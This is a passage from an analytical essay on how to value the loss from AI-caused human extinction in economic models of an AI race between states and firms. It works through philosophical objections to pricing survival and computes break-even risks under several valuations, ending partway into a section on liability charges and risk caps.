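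A related puzzle is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. A large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile, however little you trust the stranger. Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, considers whether concern about AI is an example. It is not one if the risk is 5 or 10 per cent, as many sources in earlier sections assume. The objection is stronger against someone who cites a vast future to justify a project with almost no chance of reducing that risk.

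The problem remains for people who are unsure whether future lives count in full. Someone who thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that they do, and who weights the loss by that chance, still gets an expected loss of 10^14 lives, which is 12,500 times the number of people alive today.

One way out is to limit how much value the future can have. For example, let the value of N lives be

N ÷ (N + 100 billion)

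This value can approach 1 but never reach it. Eight billion lives have a value of 0.074, so losing the whole future is at most 13.5 times as bad as losing 8 billion lives. The plan with a 1 in 10^40 chance is then almost worthless.

The drawback of this solution is that extra lives eventually count for almost nothing. Increasing the future population from 10^16 to 10^17 adds 90 quadrillion lives, but under this formula they are worth no more than the first 900,000. The value of saving people today might also depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt, because past lives would use up part of the limit. The results also depend on the choice of limit. Replacing 100 billion with 10 trillion in the formula makes extinction about 1,250 times as bad as losing 8 billion lives, instead of 13.5 times.

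A planner could instead ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Weitzman objects that such cut-offs are arbitrary, and they can also fail when risks accumulate. With a cut-off of one in a million, a planner would ignore the risks from 100,000 separate projects if each risk were just below the cut-off, although the combined chance of disaster would be nearly 10 per cent.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory must either accept fanaticism, sometimes refuse a far greater benefit because it is very slightly less likely, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A limit on value leads to the second result. This is probably the least harmful of the three for a race model, because the limit keeps D finite and still lets a serious risk of extinction outweigh an ordinary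 prize.

### What a democratic government can act on

Shulman and Thornley, who sympathise with longtermism (the view that making the long-term future go well should be a priority), argue that democratic governments should not base policy on the full value longtermism places on avoiding extinction. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, even a tiny reduction in risk justifies almost any sacrifice by the living. A government might pay scientists large salaries to stay out of slightly dangerous research, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. Most voters would withdraw their support, so no democracy could sustain such a policy. Shulman and Thornley add that there are clear moral objections to imposing the policy on voters.

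They also think that little would be lost by giving it up, because their calculation for the living already supports the most effective measures and further spending soon achieves less. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of spreading and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point.

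Concern for future people can still influence policy through what living people are willing to pay on their behalf. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild civilisation. There is some precedent for this. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on disabled access, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade people to pay more for the sake of future generations, and to commit to not pushing governments to spend more than people are willing to pay.

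The strongest reply is that the most important decision about AI may be whether to delay the technology, rather than how much to spend on safety. Suppose that a long pause would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent but, by postponing cures and economic growth, would reduce living people's remaining wellbeing by a tenth. The lower risk is worth only about a twentieth of that wellbeing to them, so a policy based only on their interests would reject the pause, while one that also counted even a modest number of future generations would accept it. The policy for the living would then leave the risk of extinction twice as high, and would no longer achieve "almost as much".

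Shulman and Thornley list very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens that voters would refuse to bear. They may be right, but such a refusal would limit what a government can do without showing that extinction would be a smaller loss. An economist predicting how a democracy will behave in a race should therefore use the value that its voters and leaders place on the future. A social planner's D can be much larger. The survey results suggest that voters' views could move towards that larger value, although agreeing in a survey that extinction is uniquely bad requires no sacrifice, unlike accepting a long delay to new medicines.

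## The view that human survival has no money price

Arguments over unborn generations and fat-tailed risks are about how large D should be. Some critics object more fundamentally that human survival is the wrong kind of thing to express in money, or that nobody has the right to use such a sum to justify endangering other people.

### Goods that people refuse to trade

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that goods differ in how we should value them, as well as in how much. We value a tool for its use and would swap it for a better one. We love a child and respect a colleague, and neither attitude involves being willing to swap them. Someone who offers to buy a child has misunderstood what kind of good a child is, however much they offer. Anderson objects that cost-benefit analysis treats lives and landscapes like tools, and that it counts what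 people pay as consumers but leaves out the reasons they would give each other as citizens.

Joseph Raz made the idea more exact in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose someone can't say whether a career in law or in music would be better. If the two were equally good, an extra $1,000 a year for the lawyer would make law the better choice. If the person still can't say which is better, the careers were not equally good. Philosophers disagree about how much the word covers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Some apply it even to goods that people can rank but can't measure in a common unit.

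Raz holds that refusing certain exchanges is part of having certain relationships. A man who would be insulted by an offer of money to leave his wife for a month might still take a well-paid job that keeps him away just as long. The money and the time apart could be the same in both cases, but he would be selling his time with her only if he accepted the first offer.

Raz's view is too strong if it means that people who value something properly never compare it with money. A parent who thinks a child is worth more than any sum has made such a comparison, and is no worse a parent for it. Human survival is also plainly better than a dollar. But it is still plausible that for some combinations of risk and gain, neither taking the gamble nor refusing it is better, and that there is no exact sum at which taking it becomes better.

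Ackerman and Heinzerling applied a similar view to environmental regulation in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002) and developed it in their book *Priceless* (2004). They argue that converting lives into dollars is a poor way to decide how much to spend on saving them, though they accept that no government can spend without limit. An AI race has all three features that they think make market prices least informative: the harm is irreversible, many people share the risk, and those who profit have no connection with those who suffer.

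A related worry is that putting a price on a good degrades it. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Procedural Values* (1994) defends this charge against the reply that a rational person should be able to reflect on the cost and importance of anything, including priceless goods. There is some evidence that prices change attitudes. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a fee. Executives deciding whether to risk extinction may not behave like these parents, but they too might feel entitled to take a risk they had paid for.

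### What a choice about risk implies

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that nobody can avoid pricing survival, because every decision about risk implies a price. If the US government refuses to spend $100 million on a programme that would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, it acts as if the loss to Americans were below $100 trillion, or about $294,000 each. Its regulators value a statistical life at around $10 million. The choice is the same whether or not anyone works out the implied figure, but working it out lets voters ask why the government values protection from extinction at a thirty-fourth of the usual rate.

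This is a good argument for doing the calculation, but the result depends on the government's beliefs as well as its values. If officials think the programme would cut the risk by only one in 50 million, the same refusal implies only that they value the loss at less than $5 quadrillion, or $14.7 million per American, which is consistent with the regulators' VSL. They might also expect another country to pay. Chevalier's figure of $0.75 million per life for asteroid defence is open to the same doubts.

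Even when a country's beliefs are known, a single decision gives only an upper or lower limit on D. In the two-country game from the first section, going fast against a careful rival is the better choice only if D is below 3 times the prize when p is 10 per cent, or below 30 times the prize when p is 1 per cent. A country that holds back at 10 per cent but goes fast at 1 per cent has shown that its D is between 3 and 30 times the prize. Economists can narrow the range by observing more choices, provided that the country has a settled rate of exchange. If it finds some of the options incommensurable, it may choose differently at different times without making a mistake. The narrower range would then reflect how the country happened to choose, not a price it already had.

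Putting a price on a risk also implies permission to impose it on payment, which accepting a trade-off does not. A town that decides against a $2 million guard rail accepts some risk to its drivers, but it does not agree that anyone who pays it $2 million may remove an existing rail. Similarly, a government that declines to spend another trillion dollars on AI safety has not offered to accept an equal increase in risk in return for a trillion dollars.

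Ackerman and Heinzerling's position is therefore more workable than the reply suggests. Governments can often choose between safety measures without pricing lives, by comparing how much each measure reduces the risk per dollar. If a programme costing $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million and another at the same cost cuts it by one in 10 million, the first is better at any value of D. But this comparison can't show how large the total budget should be. Legislators could settle that by debate, as they largely do for defence spending, although critics could still calculate the limit on D that their decision implies. The reply from implied prices shows that trade-offs are unavoidable, but not that each one is a price at which people would be willing to sell survival.

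### Compensation with nobody left to receive it

Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Its usual justification is the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A policy passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still be better off. If a new airport is worth $500 million to travellers and costs its neighbours $300 million in noise, it passes, whether or not the travellers pay the neighbours anything.

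On this view, putting a sum on human extinction wrongly treats the loss as a debt that someone could settle. After extinction, there would be no developer to pay compensation, no victims or heirs to receive it, and no court to hear a claim.

The best reply is that people can receive compensation before the catastrophe, or if it doesn't happen. A test pilot accepts higher pay for a dangerous job and spends it if he survives. Under the earlier formula based on Jones's assumptions, people who accepted a 10 per cent risk of immediate death from AI would need nearly double their lifetime consumption if they survived, and above a risk of about 18 per cent no increase would be enough.

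AI might not produce gains on that scale. The highest estimates of its yearly economic value that Abraham and colleagues cite are 15 to 22 per cent of current world output. If all of that raised consumption, and everyone's consumption rose by the same percentage, it would compensate people for a risk of only about 3 to 4 per cent. Much faster growth or longer lives would compensate for a higher risk. The compensation test can therefore be applied even when the possible loss is extinction, and on these figures an AI with a 10 per cent risk fails it.

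A race makes the compensation test harder to pass in practice, because the winner has no obligation to share. Hypothetical compensation is a poor defence to offer people who bear the risk and will receive nothing. Economists usually defend it by pointing out that governments adopt many policies, so a family that loses from an airport may gain from next year's hospital, and most people come out ahead over a lifetime. No later policy could make up for extinction. This is a reason to require actual compensation for a risk of extinction, even if hypothetical compensation is enough for projects such as airports.

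### Risks that nobody accepted

Anderson doubted that the wage studies behind the value of a statistical life (VSL) show what people think their lives are worth, because many workers take dangerous jobs to meet their obligations to their families. Those workers at least accept the job and receive the wage, whereas an AI race between two countries endangers billions of people who have not agreed to the risk and may not share in any benefits.

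If every risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, nearly all activity would stop, so the objection can't depend on that rule. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airlines endanger the people below. We tolerate these risks because they are small and because most people both impose them and benefit from them. Pedestrians, for example, ride in buses and eat food that lorries deliver. A 10 per cent risk of extinction isn't small, and when one country takes the whole prize, most of the people at risk don't benefit.

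One answer, in the spirit of Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery, is that AI could be in everybody's interest even if they haven't agreed to it. But a surgeon still needs a conscious patient's consent, however good the odds. Average life expectancy can also rise while some people's falls. Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds ten years to every life. Anyone with fewer than 40 years left would gain life in expectation, and anyone with more would lose. An 80-year-old's expected remaining years would rise from nine to about 15, while a child's would fall from 70 to 64. Unlike surgical patients, they can't each choose for themselves, because everyone shares the danger.

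Expected benefits are a better answer when they are large enough for nearly everyone to gain. If AI added 1,000 years to every life, that child would have a strong reason to accept the 20 per cent risk. Even then, some people might refuse on religious grounds, or because they prefer a normal life to a gamble on a very long one. The calculation doesn't settle the moral question of how much their refusal should count.

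Democratic approval is the other main answer. Elected governments build nuclear power stations and go to war without asking each citizen, and they can claim authority to do so because citizens can vote them out. A majority that votes to race would also share the danger, which makes the vote fairer than one that puts only a minority at risk.

A vote has authority only over the people who can take part in it. The United States and China together have about 22 per cent of the world's population. Even if every citizen of both countries approved of the race, more than three-quarters of the people at risk would have had no say. Many people in those two countries are children, who cannot vote. An international agreement could bring in the approval of more countries, but it would also be a way to stop the race, and countries that could make one would have less need to gamble.

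Consent is much less of a problem when a government prices lives to protect them, as in Shulman and Thornley's calculation. A taxpayer may disagree with the budget, as with any budget, but the government is not endangering them for someone else's profit.

### What extinction ends besides lives

All the objections so far could apply to a disaster that killed many people and left others alive. To show what is special about extinction, Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon, but other people will outlive them.

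In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler used two thought experiments to show how much humanity's survival matters to people alive now. In one, you will live out your normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. In the other, nobody dies early, but humanity has become infertile. Scheffler conjectured that many activities would come to seem pointless. A cancer researcher whose work might take 50 years would have an obvious reason to stop, and he thought people might also lose heart in activities where the reason is less obvious, such as writing history or composing music. If he is right, much of the meaning in our lives depends on strangers who do not yet exist.

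This is a conjecture about how people would react. The value of friendship, good food and the relief of pain doesn't obviously depend on a distant future, and people have carried on with ordinary work in wars they did not expect to survive. Still, the thought experiments show a gap in VSL. If one of the workers in Sunstein's wage example dies, the rest of the world survives, perhaps including his children. His wage doesn't reflect what he would want for risking their lives too.

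In the infertility case, multiplying VSL by the number of early deaths gives a loss of zero. But if losing the future made each remaining year of life a tenth less valuable, the loss would be about $2.5 quadrillion, using the earlier count of life-years. Economists could in principle include such a loss in D by asking people what they would pay for humanity to outlast them. A sudden extinction by AI is harder to treat this way, because nobody would be left to feel demoralised. Part of the loss would come earlier, as dread of the risk. The rest would count only if the defeat of people's hopes for the future is bad for them even when they never find out.

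A different view is that humanity should survive because it has final value, meaning value in itself and not merely as a means to something else. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) contrasts this reason for ensuring that humanity lasts with another, which is to maximise the number of happy lives. On the final-value view, the proper response to something with such value is to sustain it. Someone who loves a great cathedral, for example, wants it to stand but doesn't have to want as many cathedrals as possible.

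The two reasons lead to very different values for D. If happy lives are what counts, the loss is proportional to the number of future people, which is why Bostrom's estimates are so large. If humanity itself is what counts, a modeller could add the same amount for its end whether the future would have held 10 billion people or 10^16. That would also explain Parfit's judgement about the last 1 per cent of humanity without counting unborn lives.

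Frick also discusses the intuition of neutrality, which is that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Using this intuition to leave future people out of D runs into incommensurability again. If "neutral" meant "equally good", a world where a certain person has a good life and a world where she has a better one would both be exactly as good as a world without her, and so as good as each other. But the world where she has the better life is clearly better, so "neutral" has to mean that the worlds with and without her are incommensurable.

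The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because combining something neutral with a real gain or loss can make the whole neutral. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, which is bad, and prevent the births of many more, which is supposed to be neutral. If preventing those births is incommensurable with allowing them, extinction as a whole may be neither better nor worse than survival, despite the deaths. Unborn people could then affect the overall judgement, although the intuition was meant to leave them out of the calculation.

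Other philosophers explain the additional loss in terms of human achievements. *Unfinished Business* develops Jonathan Bennett's idea that early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business undone. On a natural reading, the loss depends on which projects remain, so it could shrink as people completed them, even if trillions of lives were still to come.

These views seem to imply that humanity's final value would be a reason to keep it going even if every later generation were going to live in misery. Fanciullo (2024) argues against adding humanity's own value to the welfare of future lives. But according to an abstract of a paper by Owen Clifton on the Queen's University website, counting only welfare has a similar problem. Losing a utopia seems terrible and losing a dystopia doesn't, even though the dystopia might contain more happiness on balance. For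 example, a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living could have more happiness in total than 10 billion who flourish. Clifton considers whether the value of rational activity would explain the difference better.

If an AI killed everyone, the size of the loss beyond the deaths themselves may depend on what "humanity" means. Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that people who discuss extinction often mean different things by the word, and that the meaning they choose is connected with what they value about humans. The AI would end humanity in the sense of our biological species, but someone might claim that machines could carry on humanity in the sense of a tradition of reasoning and art. On that view, the 8 billion deaths would be just as bad, but the amount added for the end of humanity would be smaller.

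### Philosophers who see no further loss

Some philosophers deny that extinction is bad in itself. In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), James Lenman noted that humanity will die out eventually and argued that, from an impersonal standpoint tied to no particular time or generation, it doesn't matter whether this happens sooner or later. A person usually benefits from dying later, but humanity as a whole is not someone who can enjoy a longer life.

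Lenman's conclusion has less effect on D than it might seem, because he thinks the timing of extinction does matter from the standpoint of a particular generation. People alive now have children and unfinished projects. Since the governments and firms in a race consist of such people, they have a reason to count the loss even if its timing doesn't matter from an impersonal standpoint.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar result in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017) using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and inflict psychological trauma. Only the last two count for a contractualist, because they are complaints that actual people could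 make.

On this view, an AI disaster that killed everyone would still be a grave wrong, since each of 8 billion people would have a complaint, but extinction would not add a further wrong to those deaths. Contractualists also compare complaints person by person and generally refuse to add them together, so most of them would reject $80 quadrillion as a measure of the wrong. They would ask whether any developer's reason for racing was stronger than one person's reason to avoid a 10 per cent risk of death. Finneron-Burns's argument is about what makes extinction wrong, though, and an outcome can be bad even if no one has been wronged.

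Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute the exclusion of people who might never exist. They argue that nothing inherent in contractualism stops its supporters from giving these people weight. If Finneron-Burns and Frick believe that the loss of those lives does not help make extinction wrong, they need a further argument.

### How far the objections reach

Scheffler and Frick give reasons to think that D should include something beyond VSL multiplied by population, although neither offers a way to measure it. Lenman and Finneron-Burns give reasons to keep that addition small. The compensation objection also affects the size of D, because it supports using the larger of the two earlier valuations, which is based on the payment people would accept to bear the risk.

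Consent mainly affects who may use the figure. A health ministry that values each life at $10 million can use that figure to decide how much to spend on protecting people. A developer might use the same figure to argue that its expected profits exceed the value of the expected deaths. The arithmetic could be correct in both cases, but the developer would be using a figure meant for protecting people to justify putting them at risk without their consent. The developer would have a stronger case if the people affected were compensated and could vote on the risk, but a race provides neither.

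Incommensurability is the only objection to having a figure at all, and it matters little for models that only predict behaviour. A criminologist who studies bribery has to know how large a bribe an official will take, and recording the amount doesn't imply approval. A race model can likewise record how much risk a government will run for the prize, and can measure it in units of the prize instead of money. Policy advice doesn't have to use money either. *Value typology in cost-benefit analysis* (Baum 2012) distinguishes the usual money-based analysis from versions based on social welfare and on intrinsic value, and the intrinsic-value version could include the final value of humanity.

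Changing the unit doesn't remove the problem if a government has no fixed rate for trading survival against winning. Suppose it is sure that extinction is between 2 and 20 times as bad as winning is good, but finds no ratio in that range more accurate than the others. In the two-country game, with a careful rival, it should stay careful if going fast brings a risk above 15 per cent, and go fast if the risk is below 1.5 per cent. Between those levels, the government's values don't determine which choice is better. An economist could get a definite answer there by picking a single figure for D, but that answer would depend on the economist's judgement rather than the government's.

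## How the choice of figure changes the predicted race

The estimates of D in the earlier sections run from a few hundred trillion dollars to sums with no upper limit. Some of the race models' predictions depend heavily on which estimate is used, and others don't change at all.

### One prize and four losses

Every input to this comparison is an assumption. Suppose a safe win is worth $20 trillion a year for ever to the state that achieves it. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the prize, V, is then $400 trillion. This is generous to the winner, because $20 trillion a year is within the range that Abraham and colleagues cite for the whole world.

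The smallest D counts only lost national income. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, a round figure from RSM's *American economy is a resilient beast even as job creation slows*. Losing that output forever costs $600 trillion at the same discount rate. The other estimates of D multiply the number of lives by an assumed value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. The break-even risk, V ÷ (V + D), is the highest risk at which a state gains by building while its rival builds nothing.

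| What D counts | D | D ÷ V | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national income | $600 trillion | 1.5 | 40% |
| 340 million American lives | $3.4 quadrillion | 8.5 | 10.5% |
| 8.2 billion lives worldwide | $82 quadrillion | 205 | 0.5% |
| 10 quadrillion future lives too, undiscounted | $100 million quadrillion | 250 million | 1 in 250 million |

At a 5 per cent risk, a government that counts only income or American lives is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that counts everyone alive is in a coordination game.

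The figures for American lives are slightly out of date. The population is now about 343 million, according to The Straits Times' *US population poised for historic decline under Trump’s immigration crackdown*. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses based on 2025. With both updates, D is $4.9 quadrillion and the break-even risk falls from 10.5 to 7.6 per cent.

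Whose deaths a government counts matters far more than this. A government that counted only American lives would have to value each at about $240 million to bring the break-even risk down to 0.5 per cent. A leader who wanted the whole prize but counted only the lives of a million supporters would have a D of $10 trillion and accept a risk of 98 per cent.

Counting foreign lives lowers the break-even risk less if their value depends on income. The earlier estimate of $13.5 quadrillion, which scales VSL to each country's income, gives a break-even risk of 2.9 per cent. Counting future people has little effect on the break-even risk at ordinary discount rates. At 1 per cent a year, the 10 quadrillion future lives add $10 quadrillion to D, which lowers the risk only from 0.49 to 0.43 per cent.

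An official VSL may also be a poor guide to what a government will do. Chevalier estimated that the United States pays about $0.75 million per expected life saved from asteroids. At that rate, the lives of all Americans are worth $255 trillion, which is less than the lost income, and the break-even risk is 61 per cent.

The estimate of the prize is no more certain than the estimate of the loss. If the winner gained only a quarter as much, the break-even risks in the first three rows would be 14, 2.9 and 0.1 per cent. Lowering the discount rate from 5 to 3 per cent would raise the second row from 10.5 to 16 per cent. The first row would stay at 40 per cent, because income and the prize would grow in proportion.

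Twenty trillion dollars a year would also raise US output by two-thirds, and people value each extra dollar less as they get richer. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, the gain is worth 60 per cent of its face value. The break-even risk for American lives is then 6.6 per cent.

### The same figures when restraint means going slower

In the RAND game, restraint only slows the two states down. If a careful state beats a fast one a fifth of the time, mutual care is stable when the risk of catastrophe is above 0.3 × V ÷ D, where V is the value of winning and D is the damage from a catastrophe. This threshold is 20 per cent if D includes income, 3.5 per cent if it includes American lives and 0.15 per cent if it includes the lives of everyone in the world.

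The three figures also lead to three different outcomes in the model by Roussel and colleagues. For equal states at a 15 per cent risk, the outcome changes when the value put on a catastrophe passes 1.6 times the value of the prize, and again when it passes 8.9 times. Lost income puts the catastrophe at 1.5 times the prize, and the states race. American lives put it at 8.5 times, and the result depends on trust. Lives worldwide put it at 205 times, and pausing is the only stable outcome.

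Valuing American lives puts D just below the upper threshold, and a VSL of $10.5 million would be enough to cross it. The updated population and VSL put D at 12 times the prize, so the model would then predict a pause that requires no trust. It would be unwise to rely on this prediction, because the threshold depends on technological uncertainty. If that uncertainty were doubled, the upper threshold would be only 2.2, and a VSL of $10 million would be more than enough to cross it.

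### A prize that also counts lives

The first table compares lives lost with money gained, which is inconsistent if AI would also save lives. In Jones's model, halving the death rate makes a life worth a third more. If AI halved the death rate for everyone whose death counts in D, the prize would grow by a third of D, or by D if AI instead doubled the value of each remaining life.

| What D counts | Prize is income only | Lives worth a third more | Lives worth twice as much |
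|---|---|---|---|
| US national income | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| American lives | 10.5% | 31% | 53% |
| Lives worldwide | 0.5% | 25% | 50% |

In the last column, a government that counts lives accepts more risk than one that counts only income, so a larger D no longer means more caution. This result depends on the winner sharing the medicine. If the medicine extended only Americans' lives, by the smaller amount, a government that counted every death in the world would have a break-even risk of 1.8 per cent instead of 25 per cent.

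Counting future people doesn't necessarily push the break-even risk towards zero either. Suppose a government cares only about humanity's long-term survival, and AI that works would remove a 5 per cent chance of extinction from other causes. The government should accept a risk from AI of up to 5 per cent, whether the future would hold 10 billion people or 10 quadrillion. The break-even risk approaches zero as the number of future people grows only if the modeller includes them in the loss from catastrophe but leaves them out of the prize.

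These larger prizes apply when the alternative is no AI at all. In a game like RAND's, somebody always wins, so if a rival would develop the same medicine and share it, the medicine is not a gain from being first and should be left out of V.

### A firm's loss stops at its own worth

A company that cares only about profit can lose no more than it is worth, so calculating its break-even risk requires no estimate of the value of human life. A firm worth $1 trillion now and $11 trillion after a safe win has a V of $10 trillion, a D of $1 trillion and a break-even risk of 91 per cent. If winning would only double its worth, the break-even risk would be 50 per cent.

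*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies *Racing to the Precipice* to firms and points out that the disaster could be severe damage to critical infrastructure, from which society would eventually recover. If such damage bankrupted the firm, the firm's break-even risk would be the same as for extinction.

Adding the employees' lives hardly changes the result. Valuing five thousand employees at the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million each adds $71 billion, which lowers the break-even risk from 91 to 90 per cent. Executives may fear death far more than this implies, but a modeller would then need to know how they trade their own survival against success, which a national VSL doesn't measure.

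### Two states with different figures

Two governments may stand to lose different amounts. Abraham and colleagues suggest, for example, that one country might be better able than another to push the risks onto others.

The state with the smaller loss relative to its prize then determines the outcome, as in the earlier example of two countries that disagreed about the shared cost. At a risk of 20 per cent, a state that counts only its income would break an agreement. A rival that counts its citizens' lives expects this and builds too, even if it puts D at $82 quadrillion.

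In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a more cautious state can slightly reduce the chance of catastrophe by pausing, but it will probably lose the race. At a 15 per cent risk, a state with a D of 12 times the prize pauses even though its rival, with a D of 1.5 times, races. The rival wins 82 per cent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is 12.3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both raced.

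Two countries with different populations and incomes can have the same figure. If a country has four times as many people as its rival and a VSL a quarter as high, D is the same for both.

### A rival that is certain to deploy

In the symmetric version of Tan's model, none of these figures changes the point at which a state deploys its AI. The next table gives the highest risk at which a state deploys, depending on what it expects its rival to do. The table assumes that the investment cost is $4 trillion and that the follower gets nothing.

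| What D counts | Rival will wait | Rival will deploy, at the same risk | Rival will deploy, at a risk one point lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national income | 39.6% | 99% | 97.5% |
| American lives | 10.4% | 99% | 90.5% |
| Lives worldwide | 0.48% | 99% | Never deploys |

The "Rival will wait" column comes from Tan's survival threshold, which is the break-even risk calculated after subtracting the investment from the prize. The next column comes from his preemption threshold. The 99 per cent figure depends only on the investment and the prize.

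A difference of one percentage point in safety is enough to make D matter again. If a state thinks its rival's AI is one point safer than its own, deploying first adds 1 per cent of D to its expected loss. That is $6 trillion if D counts income, and $820 trillion, more than twice the prize, if D counts lives worldwide. If the state thinks its own AI is one point safer, Tan's saviour premium leads it to deploy at any risk, whichever of the three figures it uses. A better estimate of D is therefore of little use here without a comparison of the two systems' safety.

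### Disagreement about probability

The break-even condition can be rewritten in terms of odds, meaning the chance that catastrophe happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Mutual restraint is stable when

p ÷ (1 − p) > V ÷ D

Doubling the odds of catastrophe therefore has the same effect as doubling D, so the two kinds of disagreement can be compared directly.

Roussel and colleagues cite survey figures of 5 per cent for extinction and 31 per cent for bad or extremely bad outcomes. Using the second figure instead of the first multiplies the odds by about 8.5, while counting lives worldwide instead of lost income multiplies D by 137. Within that range of survey results, the choice of what to count causes more disagreement than the choice of probability. In the first table, raising the probability from 5 to 31 per cent changes the type of game only for a government that counts American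 lives.

Individual opinions differ much more. Growiec and Prettner attribute an estimate of below 0.01 per cent to Yann LeCun, while the scenario behind Gan's model has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The odds differ by a factor of about 30,000. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01 per cent would still gain by building alone if D were $82 quadrillion. D would have to be about $4,000 quadrillion for restraint to be worthwhile at that risk, which is possible only if future generations are given heavy weight.

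Surveys may not settle the matter soon. The study of more than 2,700 researchers that Roussel and colleagues rely on came out in 2024, before today's systems existed. Newer surveys would be useful mainly if their median crossed a break-even point. For a government that counts American lives, a rise in the median from 5 to 12 per cent would change the prediction, but a rise to 9 per cent would not.

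A modeller also has to match each probability to the loss from that outcome. Suppose the 31 per cent consists of a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 26 per cent chance of disasters a tenth as costly. With American lives at $3.4 quadrillion, the expected loss is $258 trillion, slightly less than the expected gain of $276 trillion, so a state would build alone. Applying the full cost of extinction to the whole 31 per cent raises the expected loss to more than $1 quadrillion, and the model then predicts that the state would not build alone. This error is easy to make because survey questions often use the word "catastrophe" without specifying how many people survive.

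### A thesis that joins welfare to racing

The calculations so far put a fixed D into models built for other purposes. A draft student thesis by Currie instead combines Jones's model of growth and extinction with the race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Two teams choose how much AI to use. As in Jones's simple model, each unit of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and adds a 1 per cent hazard of extinction. The team with the larger sum of head start and AI use wins, and in one example the loser gets 30 per cent less consumption than the winner.

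A planner stops at 40 units of AI, which leaves humanity a 67 per cent chance of survival. If the leading team has a head start of only 1.8 units, however, it has to use about 140 units to discourage its rival, and the chance of survival is 25 per cent. (The draft prints these chances as 0.67 and 0.25 per cent, but its formula gives 67 and 25.)

In this model, a higher value of life makes the race less dangerous but doesn't necessarily end it. If a year of life were initially worth 12 years of consumption instead of six, a planner would use no AI, but the racing teams would still reach about 80 units, with a 45 per cent chance of survival. The race would end only if the initial value were about 20 years of consumption, or if the hazard per unit rose from 1 per cent to about 3.4 per cent.

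The value of life affects the race because the follower can overtake only by using more AI than the leader, which puts everyone in more danger. This extra danger shrinks with the head start and disappears when the teams are level, so no finite value of life would stop them from racing, much as D cancels out for Tan.

The numbers deserve little weight. Currie acknowledges that the head start has no clear real-world meaning in this version of the model. The leader also deters the follower in an odd way, by making both teams so rich that winning no longer matters much. In a real race, Currie expects the growing danger of each further step to do more to deter the follower.

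### When the rival's conduct matters more

Most governments will be neither certain that a rival will deploy nor certain that it will wait. With the same prize and investment, and a 15 per cent risk whichever state deploys, the probability that the rival waits has to be above a certain level before holding back is the better choice:

| What D counts | Confidence needed that the rival will wait |
|---|---|
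| US national income | Holding back is never better |
| American lives at $10 million | 49% |
| American lives, updated figures | 30% |
| Lives worldwide | 1.4% |

A government that counts only income would deploy even if inspectors could prove that its rival had stopped. Better monitoring can't change its decision, but a larger D or a higher estimate of the risk could.

For a government that counts its citizens' lives, what it knows about the rival usually matters more than the valuation. Updating the population and the value of a statistical life lowers the confidence it needs from 49 to 30 per cent. That changes its choice only if its actual confidence is between those two levels. Evidence that raised its confidence from 20 to 60 per cent would change its choice at either valuation. If losing the race were as bad for it as winning would be good, it would need about 66 per cent confidence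 at $10 million a life, and reassurance about the rival would be even more valuable.

A government that counts everyone alive should hold back unless it is almost sure that its rival will deploy, because it needs only 1.4 per cent confidence that the rival will hold back too. A more precise D would not help it decide, since doubling D to $164 quadrillion only lowers the required confidence to 0.7 per cent. Convincing evidence that the rival will deploy whatever the government does could still change its decision.

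## Charging developers for the risk or capping it

To reduce the danger of an AI race, a government can make developers pay for the loss they expect to cause, or it can forbid any risk above a set level. Setting the charge requires a figure for D, the loss from catastrophe, while a cap on p, the probability of catastrophe, seems not to, so the cap appeals to people who think human survival has no price.

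### A liability of twice the loss

Tan proposes a charge to undo the cancellation in his model, where a shared loss drops out of the decision to deploy. Let C be a sum that the leader, and only the leader, loses if its AI causes a catastrophe. When the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − p)V − p(D + C) − I
- Follower: −pD

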